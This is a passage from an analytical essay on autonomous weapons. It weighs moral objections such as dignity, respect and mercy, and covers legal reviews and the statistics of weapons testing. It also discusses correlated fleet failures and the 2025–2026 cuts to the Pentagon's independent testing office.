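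States also have a poor record of accepting responsibility when people do make the decision. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while the ship's Aegis combat system was in a semi-autonomous mode, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. The United States later paid the victims' families without admitting liability, and Crootof uses the case as an example of states refusing responsibility. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

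These two cases cannot show how often unlawful strikes go unpunished, and both may have been honest mistakes. But a human decision to fire does not guarantee that anyone will stand trial, so keeping supervisors would preserve less accountability than one would expect from Sparrow's argument. It would still preserve some. Investigators in Kabul had video to study and a crew to question, but those investigating an unsupervised strike may have only the launch record, if the army kept one and agrees to hand it over.

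## Whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill

Suppose that engineers removed every fault described so far. A machine fights in the same trenches and villages as an army's best soldiers, and good records over several years show that it commits fewer unlawful killings than they do. It recognises surrender, holds fire in doubtful cases, and keeps a log that investigators can read. Nobody has built one, and the drones now attacking lorries in Ukraine are nowhere near it. But people who oppose autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes would have no reason to oppose this machine, so anyone who still objects must think that a machine should not make the decision to kill even if it decides well.

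### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers should try to build such machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) does not expect them to behave perfectly in war, but is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it does not break down under strain. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which 98 per cent of surviving troops suffered psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. A robot also need not have the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which may partly explain why the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker.

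Most of Arkin's evidence is about soldiers. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General's office reported on a survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

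These answers make it hard to believe that human judgment alone protects civilians, but they are a poor guide to how machines would perform. In the survey, "mistreatment" meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting and kicking people, not killing them. A machine that never gets angry can also make mistakes that no soldier would.

Arkin concludes that better-than-human conduct is a goal "worth pursuing vigorously", which is weaker than a duty to use the machine. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, draws on a stronger principle from the philosopher Bradley Strawser. Under this principle, whoever orders people to do something good must not expose them to a potentially lethal risk that doesn't help achieve it. But remote control already removes most of that risk. The better argument for a duty is based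 on protecting civilians. If two forces could achieve the same lawful aim, a commander needs a good reason not to send the one that would wrongly kill fewer people.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to comparing machines with soldiers in this way. He points out that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others kill three. Soldiers could always refrain from such killings, so it is reasonable to demand perfection of them even though they seldom achieve it. In Sparrow's view, sending a machine that will predictably fall short makes sense only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* instead uses the average soldier's performance as the standard.

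Sparrow is right about the soldier's excuse, but the commander's position is different because either force, human or machine, will wrongly kill somebody. Sparrow also denies that local civilians' preference for the machine would make it acceptable, since an army that offers them a choice between two dangers has coerced their consent. This is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission for the war, but a weaker reason to ignore it when choosing the weapon.

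Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from making an unlawful attack. An army could put similar software on a drone operator's console. The operator would still have to decide to fire, but the software could block the shot. This would give much of the benefit without letting a machine decide to kill anyone. The thought experiment therefore counts against human approval only if the machine also does better than a person using such software.

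### Human dignity

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, distinguish two arguments from dignity. The first comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro and concerns the duties of whoever kills:

1. Killing a person is justified only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid being arbitrary, it must rest on a considered decision by someone who understands the value of a life and what its loss means.
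3. A machine understands neither.
4. So if a machine makes the decision, the killing is arbitrary, however accurate the machine is.

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, bases the second argument on the rights of the person killed. He argues that people have a right to be treated as "complete and unique human beings", above all when their lives are at stake, and that they must therefore be able to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them. A machine applies rules that somebody wrote for hypothetical cases or that it derived from past ones, so its target cannot make that appeal and has no hope of changing the outcome. Heyns concludes that the killing violates the target's dignity even if the target is a lawful one.

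If Heyns's argument is right, most of modern war is wrong for the same reason. A soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to a gunner 20 kilometres away, and nobody can appeal to a landmine or a cruise missile. Asaro's version handles artillery better, because the gunner has at least made a considered decision to fire at a particular place. But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a considered decision, and human soldiers sometimes fire without making one, as when a frightened conscript shoots at a noise in the dark.

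For reasons like these, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in a way that other weapons do not, and thinks people use the word too freely. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and other weapons also violate dignity in some of those senses. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* asks whether "dehumanizing" war would be so bad if it made war less cruel.

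A defender of dignity could reply that shelling people from a distance is also wrong, and that armies have just got used to it. A narrower reply is more convincing. In a 2013 report that Human Rights Watch quotes, Heyns complained that delegation to machines rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". Nobody can reconsider a shell in flight, but an operator with a working link can look at a man on a screen and decide not to kill him. An army that gives up this chance for convenience treats his life as not worth a few seconds of someone's attention. This argument distinguishes autonomous weapons from artillery, but it does not apply where jamming already prevents a last look.

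### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's own objection concerns what an army owes to the enemy soldiers it may lawfully kill. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat each other as persons even while trying to kill each other:

1. An attack respects an enemy only if somebody directs it at him as a person, because of something about him, such as the fact that he is fighting.
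2. When a machine selects the target, nobody decides whether this man should live or die.
3. So the attack fails to respect him.

Sparrow then points out that this argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and the officer can have the right attitude to the enemy without knowing who will die. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know either. Whoever lays a landmine cannot know, because nothing has yet determined who will step on it.

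However, anyone who calls the weapon a mere tool cannot also praise it for making complex decisions by itself, because the more it decides, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out the officer's intention. Sparrow thinks that at least some of the weapons in development have no agency, and this is surely true of a drone that compares shapes with a target profile. The argument would fit the machine in the thought experiment better.

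Sparrow therefore falls back on a second argument, that using a weapon can express disrespect. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt. Opinion surveys have found widespread hostility to robots that kill, and Sparrow interprets this as a belief that using them shows contempt for human life. If he is right, using such a weapon is disrespectful even if the weapon is only a tool and its missile is identical to one a pilot would have fired.

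This avoids the comparison with cruise missiles, since people may regard two similar weapons differently. But it makes the objection depend on attitudes that could change, and Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker" than critics would like. People may also dislike killer robots mainly because they expect the robots to malfunction, in which case their hostility is not evidence that using them is disrespectful.

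Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016), which has the same title as Sparrow's article. They call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They also argue that if an army may send soldiers, and a machine would kill fewer civilians, then sending the machine is consistent with respect. The first point is strong when applied to present weapons. The second does not answer Sparrow's complaint, which is on behalf of the enemy soldier, because sparing civilians does not show respect for him. Still, the critics face a real difficulty. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, who share their unease, write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him.

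### Acting for the right reasons

Another objection concerns the killer's reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules that a computer could follow. The thought experiment sets this aside by assuming that the machine judges well. Their other argument, which would still apply, is that whoever takes a life in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the enemy threatens innocent people. A machine acts only on inputs and settings, not for reasons, so in their view something is morally missing from its killings, even if it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have.

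They compare the machine to a sociopath who joins the army and obeys all the rules but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited thousands of such soldiers, even if their record was clean. Most would also be uneasy about a racist soldier who killed only lawful targets but did so out of hatred.

A shell does not act for reasons either, but it does not choose anyone, and the gunner who fires it may have good reasons. The same distinction leads to an odd result with landmines. Suppose an army improves its mines to explode under soldiers but not under children. Purves and colleagues accept that the new mines are open to an objection that the old ones were not, because only the new ones choose whom to kill. They can accept this because they think other considerations, such as the children's lives, may outweigh the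 objection. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which disputes their argument, describes it as an argument that using the machines is impermissible. But Purves and colleagues allow that a machine might improve on soldiers enough to justify its use.

The objection that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons is harder to defend given that real soldiers kill out of panic, hatred or obedience, as well as for good reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, the objection would favour soldiers only if they always acted for the right reasons. That goes slightly too far, because an army could reasonably value good motives that are common but not universal. But the argument does show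 that the objection depends on soldiers' actual motives.

The answer also depends on whether machines can respond to moral reasons. The Gradient maintains that people who say machines cannot appreciate reasons have an outdated picture of AI. Language models can now state the moral considerations in a case and weigh them in words. Accuracy figures cannot settle whether the models act because of those considerations, as a person does, since that is a question about minds. The small computer in a cheap drone plainly does not.

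### Mercy and refusal

The thought experiment counts only unlawful killings, but the law also permits many killings that it does not require. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell refrained from shooting at an enemy soldier who was running half dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. People sometimes spare an enemy out of pity, but a machine that always used the force the law allowed would kill him. The flawless machine could therefore kill more people than soldiers do, even if it never broke the law.

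Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that this argument can rest on consequences alone, so its strength depends on how often soldiers show mercy. Human Rights Watch cites research by a retired US Army Ranger who found that people intensely resist killing each other. Arkin cites similar evidence for a different purpose. In a study of American infantry in the Second World War, about 80 per cent of the men had the opportunity to fire at the enemy during an engagement, but only 15 per cent did. Historians have questioned how those figures were gathered. Even if the figures are right, a man who does not fire may be frightened or confused rather than merciful. Soldiers' feelings can also endanger civilians, as the Iraq survey indicates.

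The argument about mercy also counts against shells, mines and cruise missiles, which cannot spare anyone after launch. Engineers could largely answer it by programming a machine to spare anyone who is running away or unarmed, even where the law would allow an attack. This would not be mercy, since the machine would feel nothing, but it would save the man with the trousers.

Human Rights Watch raises a more serious problem, which is that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, while autonomous weapons never would. A massacre with rifles or remotely controlled drones needs many people who are willing to kill, but with unsupervised drones a few technicians might be enough. A small crew can also destroy a town with heavy bombs, but bombs cannot kill the members of one group and spare their neighbours. Drones might be able to, and the more accurate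 they are, the worse this danger becomes. A ruler willing to order a massacre would ignore a rule requiring human supervision, so this is mainly an argument for preventing the weapons from being built and sold.

### The Martens clause

A moral objection does not make a weapon illegal, but one provision of the law of war, the Martens clause, refers directly to morality. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899 and now appears in Additional Protocol I.

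Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. Human Rights Watch argues that humanity and public conscience are independent standards under the clause, and that a weapon which conflicts with either is arguably unlawful. A more modest interpretation uses them to settle doubts about what other rules mean. Critics of a ban think the clause applies only where the law has gaps, and that gaps are rare because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. Human Rights Watch answers that those rules cover autonomous weapons only in general terms.

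In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens clause an effective way of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. But the court did not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful. If the clause could not settle that question, it is unlikely to be enough on its own to outlaw autonomous drones.

The history of blinding lasers suggests that the Martens clause is better used to persuade states to make a new rule. Experts at a series of ICRC meetings largely agreed that such lasers would offend against humanity and public conscience, though there was no consensus that existing law forbade them. Governments then banned them in a CCW protocol before armies had used them widely. The clause helped persuade states to adopt that ban, and it could do the same for autonomous weapons.

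However, it would support arguments on both sides. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC thinks that humanity in this sense requires both compassion and the ability to protect people. A machine has no compassion, but the one in the thought experiment would protect civilians better than soldiers do. Public conscience is also hard to establish, because survey respondents react to whatever machine they imagine.

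Amoroso and Tamburrini instead treat the basic rules of humanitarian and human rights law as peremptory norms, which states may not set aside for the sake of good consequences. They infer that weapons that kill people must be under meaningful human control. This inference is the weak point of their argument. States may not deliberately attack civilians, whatever the benefits, but that rule does not settle whether dignity forbids letting a machine select an enemy soldier as a target, which is what the two sides dispute.

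### Which objections would remain, and for which targets

| Objection | What else it condemns | Would it remain however accurate the machine became? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity: no considered decision (Asaro) | Landmines; the conscript who fires in panic | Yes, unless the machine understood what a death means |
| Dignity: no appeal to a human (Heyns) | Shells, landmines, cruise missiles | Yes |
| Respect: nobody decides who dies | Little, if the machine counts as the killer; landmines, if it is a tool | Yes |
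| Respect: the weapon expresses contempt | Whatever people come to see as contemptuous | Only while people see it that way |
| Right reasons | Soldiers who kill from hatred | Yes, unless machines came to act for reasons, but lives saved could outweigh it |
| Loss of mercy | Shells, landmines, cruise missiles | No, if engineers set limits stricter than the law |
| Loss of refusal | Heavy bombs, in part | Yes, and accuracy would make it worse |

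None of these objections shows that an army must refuse a machine that would save many civilians. The one that applies most specifically to autonomous weapons is the narrow objection from dignity, that it is wrong to give up a human decision about a particular person when keeping it is feasible. This objection would still apply however good the machine became, but it would make little difference to a commander who must choose between the flawless machine and a force that kills more civilians. It is a separate problem how much weight a government should give such an argument when it doubts that the argument is sound.

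The ethicist Wendell Wallach goes further in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) and proposes classifying machines that select and kill people as *mala in se*, evil in themselves. He argues that they lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to judge proportionality, and that nobody can hold them responsible. Better technology could in principle provide discrimination and the ability to judge proportionality, so their absence is an odd reason to call a weapon evil in itself. Wallach accepts exceptions for defences against incoming missiles, and perhaps for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines.

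Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar distinction. The arguments from dignity do not apply to a machine that shoots down rockets, because no person is the target, so they would let Israel's Iron Dome work without a human veto in areas that officers have chosen. But they would require that an operator can still call off a strike by Brimstone, a British missile that can search an area for armoured vehicles by itself.

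Their treatment of Brimstone shows that a rule about "objects" would settle little. Lawyers on both sides are most comfortable with autonomous weapons that attack military objects, such as tanks and submarines, but tanks and most submarines have crews. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a soldier in a trench, it is no less wrong to let it decide to kill a soldier inside a vehicle or the driver of a supply lorry.

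## How far testing can show what a weapon will do

A real army has to decide whether to trust a weapon before it has years of good records like those of the flawless machine in the thought experiment, so it depends on tests. In the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) writes that control over an autonomous system consists of operators' ability to predict what it will do where they use it, including when it will fail, and their ability to correct it when it does. Operators cannot correct a weapon that flies without a communications link until its mission is over, so their control over it depends almost entirely on prediction.

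### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does what its designers built it to do under stated conditions. A system can be reliable without being predictable, or the reverse, because predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do in the conditions they will actually meet.

Suppose a munition's camera cannot see through fog, and the valley where it is used is foggy every second morning. If its crew launched it every morning, the munition would be very unreliable, failing half the time. But the crew would know exactly when it would fail, and could wait for the fog to lift.

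Scharre recounts that on the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the aircraft suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost them. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there, even though the date line's location was well known.

According to Scharre, most complex autonomous systems behave as expected most of the time, so it is a mistake to call them simply "unpredictable". But their users do not know where the safe conditions end, and this can matter more to a commander than the failure rate. If a weapon fails one time in twenty for a known reason, the commander can keep it on the ground when that reason applies, but he or she cannot plan for a weapon that fails one time in a thousand for reasons nobody has discovered.

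Understanding why a system works helps to predict what it will do in new conditions. Engineers who understand how a shell flies can calculate its range at a temperature they have never tested. They cannot do this with a neural network, which is software whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values learned from examples. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) therefore treats understandability and predictability as separate requirements. *Mystery Machines* (2020), the institute's announcement of the study, says it is unclear what either word means for military AI, or how to measure whether a system is understandable or predictable enough.

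Older automatic weapons are easier to analyse. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Both systems have still been involved in tragic accidents. Tracing a fault after an accident is useful, but engineers may not find the fault in time to prevent one.

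### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

Software that recognises lorries is trained on pictures of lorries. It may fail to recognise one that is burnt out, half covered in snow or loaded with hay if the training pictures included nothing similar. UNIDIR (2021) explains that an autonomous system needs complete, accurate data from its surroundings that resemble the data its developers used, and that such data are hard to collect in war. The system may therefore perform worse in the field than in tests, with failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The institute's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the main technical problems.

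Performance can also decline after a successful test, a problem that *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls drift. If tank crews start welding cages over their turrets to stop drones, software trained on last year's tanks has to recognise a vehicle that looks quite different.

Some of the changes are deliberate. Scharre distinguishes hacking into a system, feeding it false data, and "behavioral hacking", or exploiting what it predictably does. A munition that always dives on anything shaped like a radar will also dive on a plywood copy of one. Predictability therefore has a drawback, because an enemy who captures a few of the weapons can learn how they behave.

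Neural networks also make mistakes that people would not think to test for. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image classifiers labelled patterns as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. Those classifiers are obsolete, and today's are far better at ordinary recognition. The study still shows why a high confidence score is not enough to let a weapon fire, since the score can be very high even when the software is completely wrong.

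Weapons that work well alone may behave differently together. Ten munitions over one valley form 45 pairs in which one could interfere with the other, and a hundred form 4,950. One munition may wrongly identify the smoke from another's strike as a target, or several may dive on the same lorry while another lorry escapes. The enemy's machines add combinations that no test range can reproduce, and interactions of this kind could also lead the fleets of armed boats described earlier to start a war.

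Software updates are a more ordinary cause. Retraining a network to recognise caged tanks changes the values it also uses to recognise buses, so a repair in one place can cause a fault elsewhere. Conventional code has errors too. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 per thousand lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain about 2,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but some may cause problems only in certain conditions, as the date line fault presumably did.

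### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon passes every one of n trials. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails will often get through a short series of tests. If p is the chance of failure in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

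(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. If a weapon's failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95 per cent of such test series would include a failure. The bound is not an estimate of how often the weapon actually fails.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures to expect in 10,000 strikes at that rate | Time needed at one trial every ten minutes, day and night |
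|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 7 months |

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, testers need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

The testers must also decide what counts as a failure. Attacking a school bus is a much worse failure than missing a tank, and testers can measure how often it happens only if they include buses in the trials. If the tank is the only vehicle on the range, even 30,000 perfect hits would not show the danger to other traffic.

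Trials can just as easily fail to be independent. Suppose a team films 30 flights, takes a thousand pictures from each, and the software classifies all 30,000 correctly. Pictures from one flight show nearly the same vehicles in the same light, so the results may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. The upper bound on the error rate would then be closer to one in ten than to one in ten thousand.

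Armies can run many tests cheaply by feeding stored pictures to the software or simulating whole missions. These tests are good for finding faults and checking that an update has not brought back old ones. But stored pictures contain only what somebody thought to collect, and a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its programmers gave it.

### When the battlefield differs from the trials

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose that a share w of real engagements take place in conditions that the trials did not cover. If the weapon fails at rate a in the conditions they did cover and at rate b in the others, then:

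failure rate in the field = (1 − w) × a + w × b

Suppose a weapon has passed 30,000 trials, so that its failure rate in engagements of the tested kind is below 1 in 10,000. If only 2 per cent of real engagements are of an untested kind, and the weapon fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent, a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 bound. Another 30,000 trials of the old kind would not help, because they would only reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate in engagements of that kind.

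An enemy benefits from increasing both w and b. Bad weather occurs regardless of the weapon's weaknesses, but an enemy who finds a decoy or paint pattern that works will use it wherever possible. If a trick that defeats the software half the time comes to be used in a fifth of engagements, the failure rate rises to 10 per cent.

Countermeasures may put civilians at greater risk. If an army disguises its supply lorries as ordinary traffic, the attacker's engineers may widen the target profile to catch them, and the new profile will also match more civilian vehicles. A weapon can also become more dangerous without getting worse at recognition, because the same error rates make civilians a much larger share of its victims in a place with few fighters.

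Testers should hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. But such a team has only a few weeks and its own ideas, while a real enemy can look for weaknesses throughout the war, using soldiers whose lives depend on finding one.

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), confidence in a system requires a claim about what it will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the tests resemble real use closely enough to support the claim. The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that the system behaves repeatably and that evidence stays current. AI agents that plan, use tools and remember earlier tasks weaken all eight, so a system may pass every required test without giving good grounds for trust in the field. The paper covers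 software that helps commanders manage battles and excludes simpler machine learning of the kind found in a cheap drone. A drone with fixed software is easier to test than such an agent, because at least it does not change between missions. But the argument that tests resemble real use is still the weak point for any weapon that faces an enemy who adapts.

### What recent trials have reported

Officials can announce that a weapon has passed its tests without publishing a failure rate. In the week of 9 November 2026, the German armed forces tested two loitering munitions, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, partly at their weapons test centre in Meppen. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that the trials examined whether the munitions could reliably hit designated targets and whether their warheads worked on impact.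 The procurement office announced that both had passed, but disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rates. Even if the testers had fired twenty munitions and all had hit, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 14 per cent.

These trials covered only the approach to a target through to the explosion, so they also did not test target selection. In normal use, a human operator authorises the strike. The results are useful evidence that the munitions can hit a tank somebody has picked, but not of what they would attack if left to search alone. The office did not present the trials as final approval, and both munitions still have to complete qualification before the German army starts equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

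A Swedish drone came closer to that in September 2026. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone selected a target and bombed it successfully, relying on a map that a person had drawn. This proves that the drone can do it, but one success is very weak evidence of reliability. By the same 95 per cent standard, it is compatible with a weapon that fails 19 times in 20. The result also depended on the map, and the drone may fail with a bad one.

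The war in Ukraine has produced far more strikes than any test range could, under real jamming and against a real enemy. But the hit rates reported from there mostly measure how well weapons steer towards a target that a pilot has chosen. To show how a weapon performs unsupervised, a trial report would need to give the number of searches, the number of civilian vehicles and decoys on the range, the number of attacks on each, the weather and jamming, and whether the developers knew the layout in advance. An army may have good reasons to keep some of these details from the enemy, but withholding them prevents outsiders from checking its claims about the weapon's reliability.

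### One fault in a whole fleet

Scharre's most important point is that a flaw in one munition is probably present in every identical munition, because they share the same software. All of them may therefore fail in the same conditions, whereas when one soldier misunderstands an order, others may not. An enemy who learns to fool one munition can also fool the rest.

An average failure rate does not show whether weapons will fail separately or all at once. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 munitions at a time, and on average 1 per cent of them, or ten, attack the wrong target. If the failures are independent, about ten munitions go wrong on each occasion, and practically never more than thirty. If all the failures come from one shared flaw that a rare condition triggers, nothing goes wrong on 99 occasions out of 100, but on the other one all 1,000 munitions attack the wrong targets.

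The fleet with the shared flaw would probably look better in tests. It would make no errors unless the trials happened to include the rare condition, while the other fleet would keep making occasional errors that engineers could study and reduce. An army that ran thirty thousand trials without an error, all in one season and one landscape, could therefore become more confident in the more dangerous fleet.

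Scharre recommends that armies consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do before anyone could correct them, if they began to fail together. The damage depends on what the weapons carry, how far they can fly, how fast they attack and how long the failure goes unnoticed. The worst case for the army is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. If an operator had to approve each target, the flaw would remain, but the operator could stop approving targets after seeing the first few wrong ones.

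An army without live links to its weapons can reduce the danger by launching a few munitions first and inspecting the results before it sends the others, but this is slow and requires some record of what the early munitions hit. It could also equip the fleet with two programs from separate teams, so that one flaw would be less likely to affect every weapon. This roughly doubles the testing, and teams that train their programs on the same pictures may still build in the same weakness.

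### The legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but lawyers usually count no more than about twenty that are known to have a regular review procedure. The real number may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

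For a new bullet, legal reviewers can study the wounds it causes. For an autonomous weapon, they need to know how well it tells targets from civilians in the places where the army means to use it, so their review is only as reliable as the field trials. A small state that buys the weapon abroad may have to rely on tests the seller ran in a different landscape and a different war. The software is also opaque. The first question in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Good test results could support a yes in conditions like those tested, but without an explanation there is little reason to extend that answer to others.

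Safety reviews run alongside the legal ones. According to an article from NDU Press (2017), the American forces' joint safety review applies to any weapon, whether crewed, autonomous or semi-autonomous. No weapon therefore escapes review because of a dispute over the word "autonomous".

In both kinds of review, the reviewers assume that the weapon in the field will be the one they examined. Lawyers generally accept that a significant modification requires a new review, but it is hard to judge whether retraining a network counts as one. Changing a few thousand training pictures may alter what the weapon attacks while leaving the airframe, warhead and manual unchanged. Repeating the review after every update may delay an urgent repair by months, but if reviewers skip updates, the changes accumulate until the weapon in use is no longer the one they approved.

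Richard and colleagues suggest that authorities should have to keep renewing permission to use a system. The supporting evidence would expire under stated conditions, and a named party would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval for a drone might cover one software version in one type of terrain, and lapse when the enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage. An army could rerun its stored tests overnight on each update and reserve new field trials for larger changes. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on somebody noticing the new camouflage and on an army at war being willing to ground weapons that still seem to work.

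### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Reviews and trials also need people to run and check them. In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons under the oversight of an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including one over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

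The testing office had already shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its *Reorganization* (2025), saying an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, two Democratic critics of the cuts, quote the report's findings in a letter published by Warren's office (2026). The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the weapon programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Some remaining staff had to take on programmes in fields they did not know. GAO concluded that the changes increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

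The Pentagon's complaint about delay has some merit. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts could get weapons to the troops faster, although they warned about the loss of independent oversight. In a war where camouflage and jamming change every few months, the results of a two-year test may be out of date by the time it ends. But that is a reason to test faster and more often, which takes more testers. The services still run their own trials, but they want their own programmes to succeed, and the cuts weaken the independent check on them.

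Programmes on the quicker purchasing routes already receive little of this oversight. According to the letter, in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which the services use to build prototypes and field them quickly. GAO raised the concern that the services might be choosing such routes to avoid operational testing. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has also removed all its public reports from its website.

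A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would also make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". That is the hardest part of testing, and the one for which 30 civilian posts look least adequate. The bill would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Test ranges cannot show how often weapons fail in real use, but this data could, provided that someone can find out what an unsupervised weapon did.

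### What narrow limits can repair

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that no army has tested a weapon perfectly. Shells fall short, missiles lose their targets, and armies don't require soldiers to pass 30,000 trials before going on patrol. UNIDIR (2021), summarising a 2016 paper, accepts that any complex and hazardous technology can cause unintended harm. An army that required proof of a failure rate below one in 10,000 only for autonomous weapons might end up using less accurate weapons that had never met that standard either.

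This reply is enough to reject the demand for certainty, but it leaves out a difference in how weapons fail. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A gunner whose shells sometimes fall short knows roughly where they will land and can keep people out of that area. But a munition that misidentifies a bus as a tank will fly to the bus as accurately as it would to a tank. Soldiers are unpredictable too, but they differ from one another, and their officers have long experience of how frightened and tired people behave.

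A more promising reply is to use the weapon only within narrow limits. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes little sense to ask whether military AI in general is acceptable, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself. Richard and colleagues likewise find that testers cannot support broad claims but can support narrow ones about a bounded mission, if their methods mature. Scharre thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings.

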